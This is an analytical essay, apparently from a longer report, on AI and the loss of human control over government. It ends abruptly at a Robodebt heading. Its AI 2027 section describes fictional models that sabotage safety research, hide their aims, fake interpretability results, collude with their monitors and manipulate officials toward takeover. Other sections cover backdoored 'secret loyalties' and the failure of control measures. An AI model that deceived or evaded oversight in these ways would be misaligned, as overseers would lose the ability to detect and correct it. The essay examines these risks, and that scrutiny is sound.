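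Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". The two adjectives have very different implications for claim 2. People have already lost part of their control over the technology if nobody could bring about a halt, but not if those who could order one prefer to continue. Amodei gives reasons of both kinds: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. Thezvi asked him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party, which would separate the question of desirability from that of feasibility. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. The pauses of 2026 did not test that promise, because in each of them the company intended to resume.

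## The AI 2027 scenario

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and none forced a company to choose between a long halt and its lead over a rival. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes a company that does face that choice. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. The company, a fictional American laboratory named OpenBrain, automates its research, loses control of its models and brings them into the US government. All four claims come true in one of the scenario's two endings.

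### From coding to research

OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research, and AI 2027 expresses the speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which grows at its normal rate in the story. With a multiplier of 10, AI overall therefore improves only about five times as fast.

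| Date in the scenario | Stage of automation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 handles well-specified coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best engineers at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 surpasses the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI can do every research task as well as the best people | 25 |
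| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher | 50 |

"AI 2027" assumes that extra labour brings sharply diminishing returns. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, yet they speed up its algorithmic progress only fourfold. The later jumps depend on what the scenario calls research taste, a sense of what to study next and which experiments to run. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 lacked this taste. In the scenario, models acquire it by training on open-ended research challenges, which works only because they have become good at judging results that no program can check.

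In the AI 2027 scenario, research in June 2027 would still slow by half without the human staff. By September the staff can barely follow the research, and AI 2027 compares their position to that of a board of directors. Claim 1 comes true between those dates. But a board can still dismiss the management, so this isn't enough to make claim 2 true.

### A model with its own aims

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the ones its developers intended. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. The training also rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of questions it cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 develops the aims of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoying constraint. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and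 plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's aims.

The safety team finds signs of this but no proof. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if the model had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover where the task gives no reason for them, but the probes are prone to false alarms. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, the leading Chinese laboratory, is only two months behind. Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February.

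After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The two endings begin with the committee's vote, which is 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other.

Rivalry with China explains less of what follows the first decision than it seems to. At the time of the vote, the argument for continuing is that a pause would give away a two-month lead. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders now see no reason to stop because they are winning, so the argument for continuing has shifted from necessity to preference.

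### When officials can no longer check or refuse

In the ending of *AI 2027* where the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 completes its successor, Agent-5, in November 2027, after which officials can no longer check what they hear. Agent-5 can predict which evidence would make the committee stop, and it prevents that evidence from appearing. It also supplies evidence that encourages trust, including a tool for reading a model's thoughts that gives correct results in every test but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. The older models that monitor Agent-5 are either far less capable or working with it.

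Officials can still refuse Agent-5's proposals for a few more weeks. In December 2027 powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders begin to consult it directly, and most of those with access use it for hours every day. It slants its advice and arranges favours between politicians. It doesn't attempt a coup, because people could probably still switch it off. But those who could consider it the best employee they have ever had, and would feel helpless without it. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it.

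Four conditions have to hold at this step:

1. **Concealed aims.** Agent-5 hides what it wants from people who are actively looking for signs of misalignment.
2. **Persuasive advice.** Its advice is so useful that officials who refuse it lose out to rivals who accept it.
3. **Access to institutions.** It can read the company's internal messages and talk to the people who run the government.
4. **No independent check.** Every test of its honesty depends on Agent-5 itself or on a system that it can deceive.

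AI 2027 acknowledges that the first condition might fail. In the story, OpenBrain lets its models reason in long lists of numbers, which people cannot read, instead of in English. AI 2027 says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in English that faithfully reflected their thinking, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more optimistic. The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether people would notice misalignment. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so harmful behaviour can go unnoticed even when the AI lacks superhuman cunning, but people did find out and stop the training.

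Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States, and both countries give AI a larger role in their armed forces. In 2029 they agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of the AIs it replaces. Its robots fill the special economic zones where governments have waived ordinary regulation. The violence comes only in mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of further expansion.

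Only this last step resembles the sudden takeover that Vinge imagined. Officials lose control two and a half years earlier, by following advice they are free to reject. This process resembles gradual disempowerment, except that one system plans it. Claim 4 also comes true in stages. In early 2028 a shutdown might still be physically possible, but the officials who could order one don't want it. Once AI commands the robots and the weapons, officials could not carry out a shutdown even if they wanted one.

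### The ending in which people slow down

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts directly, so the copies have to write to each other in English. Researchers also isolate earlier versions of the model and question them separately, and their accounts contradict each other. On this evidence, the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in a form that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President merges the main US competitors into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

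Researchers use Safer-1 to learn how to give a model the intended aims, and by April 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. But people again cannot check that it is aligned, because AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. Officials take Safer-4's advice in negotiations with China, and copies of it work inside the government. The crucial difference from the other ending is that the AI happens to have the aims its developers intended. People can still give it orders, but they have lost one part of human control, which is understanding what the system does.

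Few people can give those orders. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials approves changes to the rules the AI follows. When an opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI instead, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. This ending avoids an AI takeover but leaves most elected representatives with little influence over the most powerful system in the government.

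The authors recommended neither ending as a plan, although they considered slowing down the better choice. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen called for spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan he presented includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

### How the predictions have fared

A scenario with many steps is less likely to happen than any one of them. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five happen only about a third of the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that specific ones give people something to examine even when a particular one is improbable.

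Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first months with actual events. They estimated that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the fifteen predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they preferred to average by category. Later readings in 2026 were higher.

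The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time, was almost exactly on schedule compared with a typical run of the authors' 2025 forecasting model. However, it grew at only 66% of the pace in the graph originally published, which contained an error. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but its authors now put the gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

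At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The research multiplier, which matters most to the scenario, was behind schedule at the end of 2025. AI 2027 was written before METR published a trial in which AI tools made open-source programmers slower. In light of the trial, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later said that its estimate of the multiplier for early 2025 had been too high.

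The multiplier may since have caught up with the scenario, which puts it at 1.9 by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project used METR's assessment to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4 if algorithms account for half of progress. The comparison is rough, partly because AI was already helping researchers during METR's baseline period.

All these grades concern technology and business. Nobody has yet been able to grade the prediction that models will hide their aims. One reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that "aligned" is still "a claim, not a measurement". The decisive political predictions, such as the committee's vote, officials' dependence on AI advice and the rejected treaty, concern late 2027 and remain untested. A forecaster can be right about revenue and coding without understanding how a cabinet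 would react to a leaked memo. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, although they published the individual results for others to check.

### When the authors expect it now

The scenario's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. The title led many readers to think they expected it in 2027. The authors also gave medians for "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and do it faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025 these had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal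 Technology*.

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is far more demanding than the automation of coding, so Kokotajlo's 2029 and the experts' 2050 are forecasts of different events.

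The definitions explain much less of the difference over strong AGI, because strong AGI is at least as demanding as the panel's standard and the scenario authors' dates for it are still 12 to 20 years earlier. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and would be later without that assumption. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about the pace of progress or about what current progress implies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the second kind of disagreement, in which two people can predict similar benchmark scores but different dates for human-level AI because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

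### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), presents the main rival view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people learned to use them. If this view is right, AI could become very capable without the government depending on it within months.

Their first argument is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that a tool that works in testing may fail in use. A program for detecting sepsis had seemed highly accurate, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that 40% of American adults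 had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A brilliant system with no money, legal authority or access to machinery can change little. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their proposed controls include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. Under that rule, Agent-4 would not both design OpenBrain's next model and guard the company's network, as it does in the scenario.

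In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues replied that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, whereas their critics had studied some of the most cautious. One study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. In another survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The AI 2027 scenario needs rapid adoption mainly by AI laboratories, politicians and their staff, and the military. Kokotajlo and his colleagues added that once laboratories have superintelligence, it could help them overcome other obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

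This reply is convincing about access, since a minister can start asking a chatbot for advice without a procurement process or a new law. It is less convincing about dependence, because an official who uses AI every day to shorten emails can still reject its advice on a treaty, and the survey did not distinguish these uses. The reply also supports only part of claim 3. Both endings focus on a small group of leaders and contain little about how agencies would come to let AI decide on benefits or permits, where formal approval and liability could slow adoption much more.

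The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also doubts that control can work without alignment. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that audits and restricted access help with weaker systems, but expects these measures to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The slowdown ending suggests that timing matters. Locking the shared memory and questioning copies separately work there against Agent-4, whose tricks people can still uncover. In the race ending, Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system meant to catch it.

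The two sides wrote a joint statement for Asterisk and found that they agreed on more than they had expected. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal, and that alignment remains unsolved. They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early that year. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 are already some evidence against the last prediction, although people directed much of that work.

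Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if laboratories achieved recursive self-improvement. They expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold back such self-improvement. "AI 2027" predicts rapid gains once AI fully automates its own research. Both sides consider it dangerous for a company to make such gains in secret, and want developers to report capabilities and safety incidents publicly.

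They also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. The AI 2027 team adds that it might make sense to hand over important decisions once there is rigorous evidence that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. The agreement does not prevent a government from handing over such decisions sooner.

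## Gradual disempowerment and the state

In the AI 2027 scenario, one scheming system wins over a country's leaders within weeks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires no scheming or sudden leap in capability. It argues that people could lose their influence over the state even if every AI system did what its operator asked. This is the strongest version of claim 3, because it requires only that governments keep replacing people with AI wherever AI does a job better or more cheaply.

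Citizens influence a state openly, through elections and public consultations. They also influence it because it cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues suggested that this dependence may matter more than elections and consultations, and that people overlook it because every state so far has depended on its citizens.

### What a state needs from its citizens

A government needs people to pay taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army. It also needs most of them to obey the law willingly, because the police can't supervise everyone. Kulveit and colleagues drew on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance made states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and has to fear a coup or an uprising.

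AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, taxes on their profits would largely replace taxes on wages. If people's work supplied 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by half the workforce would cut that revenue by 40%, which few governments could bear for long. If work supplied only 10%, the same strike would cut it by 5%. The government would also lose much of its financial reason to educate children and keep adults healthy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a similar change in relations between states. A large population used to make a country powerful, but AI turns capital into labour, so power may come to depend on how many advanced chips a country has.

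Soldiers and police officers have a different kind of leverage. A government cannot badly mistreat the groups it recruits from, because its own forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, partly because their families may be in it. Drones have no such ties, and they would not refuse if they reliably obeyed their commanders. AI surveillance might also let the police find the organisers of a protest before it began.

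People have leverage over public administration partly because officials can use discretion. An official who thinks a rule is cruel can interpret it generously or complain to a newspaper. If AI drafted the laws, interpreted them and decided the cases, this resistance would disappear. The law might also become so complex that citizens could not use it without an AI to guide them.

Governments would still have reasons to replace officials with AI. AI can work through the night and apply a new regulation almost as soon as it takes effect, and in the long run it may cost less than they do. As long as its operators control it, it takes no bribes and builds no power base of its own. A government that kept people in these roles might also fall behind a rival that replaced them.

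### Elections without leverage

Humans can lose control of the state even if elections continue. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", crime falls, public services improve and citizens still vote. But politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. An oversight board that wants to review a decision may need another AI to explain it.

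Votes would lose force in this situation because a government could ignore them with less risk. A government that disregards an election result today risks strikes, unpaid taxes, resignations in the ministries and soldiers who stay in their barracks. Without those risks, the main obstacle would be the constitution, which is effective only if people are able to enforce it.

Governments already look after people whose work they do not need, which is a difficulty for this argument. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote, so votes can evidently protect a group that has no other leverage. But working-age judges, officials and soldiers uphold the rules that make pensioners' votes count, so the example doesn't show that votes would protect people if nobody had any other leverage.

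Kulveit and colleagues also described a possible extreme outcome, "absolute disempowerment", in which the state pursues its own survival and treats human involvement as a source of error or a security risk. They did not estimate its probability. Claim 3 depends only on the milder outcome.

### Pressure from the economy and culture

If the state alone changed, people might correct it with their money or through public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect both to weaken at the same time. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to labour. Most people's influence as customers therefore comes from their wages. If AI did most of the work, people might still grow richer in absolute terms, but they would control a shrinking share of the money that pays for campaigns, lawsuits and newspapers, while the owners of AI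 would control a growing share.

Money already buys political and cultural influence. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to sway legislation and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies have a similar interest in weak regulation, and some of the companies that invest most in AI also own large social networks.

Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect living standards, but Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that it would also make citizens financially dependent on a state that now depends on their taxes. The government could then threaten to withhold payments from people who protested.

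The argument about culture is the most speculative, because it depends on how far AI can change what people want. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear as well. AI can now write, select and pass on ideas, which could remove that limit. Voters who get their news and much of their companionship from AI might come to want different things from the state. Regulation could backfire here too, because a government that polices AI content gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct power might not help, because it would make the state more vulnerable to manipulated opinion.

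### Obedient systems

Kulveit and colleagues argued that aligning each AI system with its operator's aims would not be enough to preserve people's influence. For example, a benefits agency might use AI to handle claims at lower cost, a tax authority to collect more from AI companies, and a police force to prevent riots. Even if each system did exactly what its managers wanted, together they could produce a state that no longer needs caseworkers' labour, wage earners' taxes or the public's goodwill. Reliable systems might even speed this up, because managers hand over more work to software they trust.

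Ministers could still switch off any one of these systems, and would lose control only if the systems' combined effect became too complex to understand or too difficult to reverse. The argument gives reasons to expect both, but does not show how much automation would cause them.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the loss of human influence, for instance by tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts and policymaking. They also suggested AI delegates that represent individual citizens, and laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. They expected limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more people lose by obeying them, the greater the incentive to evade them. They wrote that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

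### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers how AI at the level of a highly skilled adult would affect government. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. A society stays free only while the state and the public are strong enough to hold each other in check.

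Technology can upset this balance. Bullock and colleagues cited research suggesting that factory employment favoured democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. That finding supports the view that people's economic role gives them political power, and AI could take much of that role away.

One way automated discretion could push a society towards despotism is perfect enforcement. Many laws are strict on paper because legislators expect officials to be lenient. Human drivers regularly roll through empty junctions without fully stopping, and police officers can let it pass. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the American road safety regulator treated it as a defect, and Tesla issued a recall in 2022. Software that detected and punished every such offence would make the law much harsher without changing its wording. Bullock and colleagues saw a possible benefit,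 since legislators might then have to repeal rules that are tolerable only when officials ignore them.

Central control is the greater danger. In the Dutch agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied, discretion over routine cases had moved to the software's designers. More capable AI could extend this to cases that still require judgement. A minister who wants 5,000 caseworkers to turn away a disfavoured group has to persuade or threaten them, and some will refuse or tell the press. If a single model decided every case, changing one instruction might be enough. Bullock and colleagues warned that very few people would end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately built in decentralised control.

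If citizens and companies adopt AI faster than the government does, the state could lose its ability to govern them. AI could help people create false identities and financial arrangements too intricate for a tax authority to follow, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than regulators can monitor. Claim 3 would not hold in that case, because officials would still make the decisions, though those decisions would have less effect.

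Automated discretion could also make a society freer. The American tax authority automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system might recognise harmless discrepancies and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

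An agency may also fail to use a capable system. Bullock and colleagues described a field evaluation in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on its warnings. A US inventory begun in 2023 listed more than 1,000 federal uses of AI, most of which produced data or supported human decisions. Some governments have since gone further, including the United Arab Emirates with its AI agents and Albania with its AI minister.

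### Coups with few conspirators

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar feared instead that a few people would use AI to seize the state. A head of government could staff the army and the ministries with AI loyal to him alone, or a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later bought. A small group might also keep the most powerful AI capabilities to itself.

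*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their firm's next model and begin to use it for their own ends. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom can refuse or talk, but advanced AI could do much of the conspirators' work. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a dictator with a completely loyal force of drones and robots could suppress uprisings. Plotters could gain control of such a force through backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, or hacking.

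Both diagnoses start from the fact that rulers currently need many people's cooperation, but they differ over who gains when that need disappears. After a coup, people would still direct public administration, though they would be few and have no legal right to do so. Claim 3 would fail because AI would be carrying out people's decisions.

The reasons Kulveit and colleagues gave for adopting AI fit the rival diagnosis better, at least at first. Leaders want AI officials because they obey, and obedient officials increase the power of whoever commands them. For control to pass to AI, leaders must become unable to judge its advice, or unable to reject it without losing to competitors. That is plausible in a war, where a commander who waits for human analysis may lose a battle. It is much less plausible for benefits and permits, because a country is unlikely to fall behind others if its housing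 office takes an extra week to decide a claim.

An AI that obeys only its operator makes a coup easier, but one that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally could replace some of the protection that soldiers provide when they disobey orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore wanted developers to build in such refusals and auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties. These measures would do little against gradual disempowerment, because each step may be legal and popular.

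### Resistance and uneven adoption

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they treat people as onlookers while technology remakes society. In his view, disruptive technological change has repeatedly produced organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that highly skilled workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

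He also expects adoption to differ between countries. The European Union has strong labour protections and strict AI rules, the Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. The mere expectation of powerful AI could also provoke a "social singularity", his term for a public reaction strong enough to redirect the technology's development. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because it alarmed people in time to prevent it.

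The criticism that gradual scenarios ignore corrective feedback is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They considered regulation, redistribution and stronger democracy as correctives, and gave reasons why each might backfire. They wrote much less about open conflict, arguing mainly that AI could help the state predict and suppress it.

Resistance works best when the other side needs the people who resist. Screenwriters could win concessions because studios needed scripts, but a strike has little force if AI can write acceptable ones. The soldiers the British government used against the Luddites could in principle have refused. If AI replaces both the workers and the soldiers, future protests will be weaker than the historical cases suggest.

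The timing of resistance therefore matters more than whether it occurs. Jedlička's strongest point is that people may act early, while the state still needs them. The workers who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026 did so before AI could replace them entirely. Mass unemployment would also be obvious. But early resistance seems less likely in public administration. When software starts to approve building permits, for example, people may first notice shorter queues and fewer errors, so few will protest.

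The reply to the point about uneven adoption is that countries compete. If some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. This reply holds only if AI gives a large advantage and rivals use it against the countries that held back. Even if Jedlička is right about the differences between countries, they are mainly evidence against worldwide disempowerment, since Claim 3 could be true in one country and false in its neighbour.

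Jedlička conceded that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He did not specify when resistance would succeed. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but leaves open whether conflict would restore people's influence or end it sooner.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them export oil or gas. Kulveit and colleagues used them as an illustration, arguing that when citizens pay little tax, they engage less in politics and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If that is right, oil states should be less democratic than comparable countries.

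Research has found some support for this. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past over a much longer period and found no general tendency for resource wealth to promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue that had largely gone to foreign companies. That timing fits the argument about taxes, since oil could make a government less reliant on taxpayers only once the government received the money.

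Norway and Botswana are important exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Botswana has held regular multiparty elections since independence in 1966, although diamonds have supplied much of its public revenue. A country with strong institutions may therefore be able to draw part of its revenue from AI profits without losing its democracy.

Oil states differ in how they treat their citizens. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil while much of its population stayed poor, but the Gulf monarchies spend heavily on healthcare, education and public jobs for citizens who cannot vote their rulers out. When a government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, their political influence seems to be at risk more consistently than their living standards.

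Oil may be too mild a test of what happens when a state needs its people less, however, because oil revenue replaces only their taxes. Oil-rich governments still depend on human officials and soldiers, and still fear revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced more than $100 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. A ruler with automated security forces would have less reason to make such concessions.

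AI revenue also differs from oil revenue because a government can own an oil field, which cannot move abroad, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A state that lived on taxes from those companies would depend on their owners. If the companies could move their profits or data centres to another country, the owners would gain the kind of leverage that ordinary taxpayers had lost.

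## Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Automated administration can do serious harm with far simpler software than the arguments about disempowerment assume. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019. The Dutch tax authority ruined thousands of families by reclaiming childcare benefits, and it used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to check. Both governments eventually stopped and apologised, and are still paying compensation.

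### How Robodebt produced debts

Australian benefits for people on low incomes depend on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, while the tax office held a figure for each person's annual pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt compared the two. The system spread the annual pay evenly across the year's fortnights and checked the average against what the person had reported for each one. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment if they could not.

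Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims a benefit from January to June and correctly reports no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing, or A$13,000 in all. If every dollar of income reduced the benefit by 50 cents, which simplifies the real rules, she would receive a demand for A$6,500.

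Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, gives the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to extracts from the official inquiry reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). An officer investigating the case above could have found that the woman stopped work in December. Under Robodebt, she had to find the evidence herself, possibly for a job she had left years before, since the scheme went back to 2010–11. If she had moved house and never saw the letter, her failure to reply had the same effect as admitting the debt.

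Staff could recalculate a debt when someone sent in better information, but they could not change the formula. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry called the software "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until people changed them. The government collected the money by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

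### Five years of warnings

Officials objected before the scheme existed. In November 2014 David Mason, who worked on benefit policy at the Department of Social Services, wrote that his side would not support the proposal because averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's own lawyers had similar doubts. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the law would have to change first. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it and told the two departments to develop the proposal.

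Within two weeks the warning had disappeared. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and stated that no new law was necessary and that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal position had reversed. The anti-corruption commission later cleared him of corrupt conduct but found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were drafting the proposal.

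By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning whether the debts were accurate and legal. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about income averaging in 2017. He remembered thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry.

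That inquiry should have ended Robodebt, but it protected the scheme instead. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to the anti-corruption commission. The royal commission found that she did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a first meeting. The Ombudsman later received that advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible at the time, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the royal commission called an abuse of power.

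The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, also rejected averaging many times. But it could rule only on debts that people appealed, and each ruling settled only that person's debt. The department went on applying the formula to everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level rulings, so later claimants could easily be unaware that others had won.

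### What stopped Robodebt and what it cost

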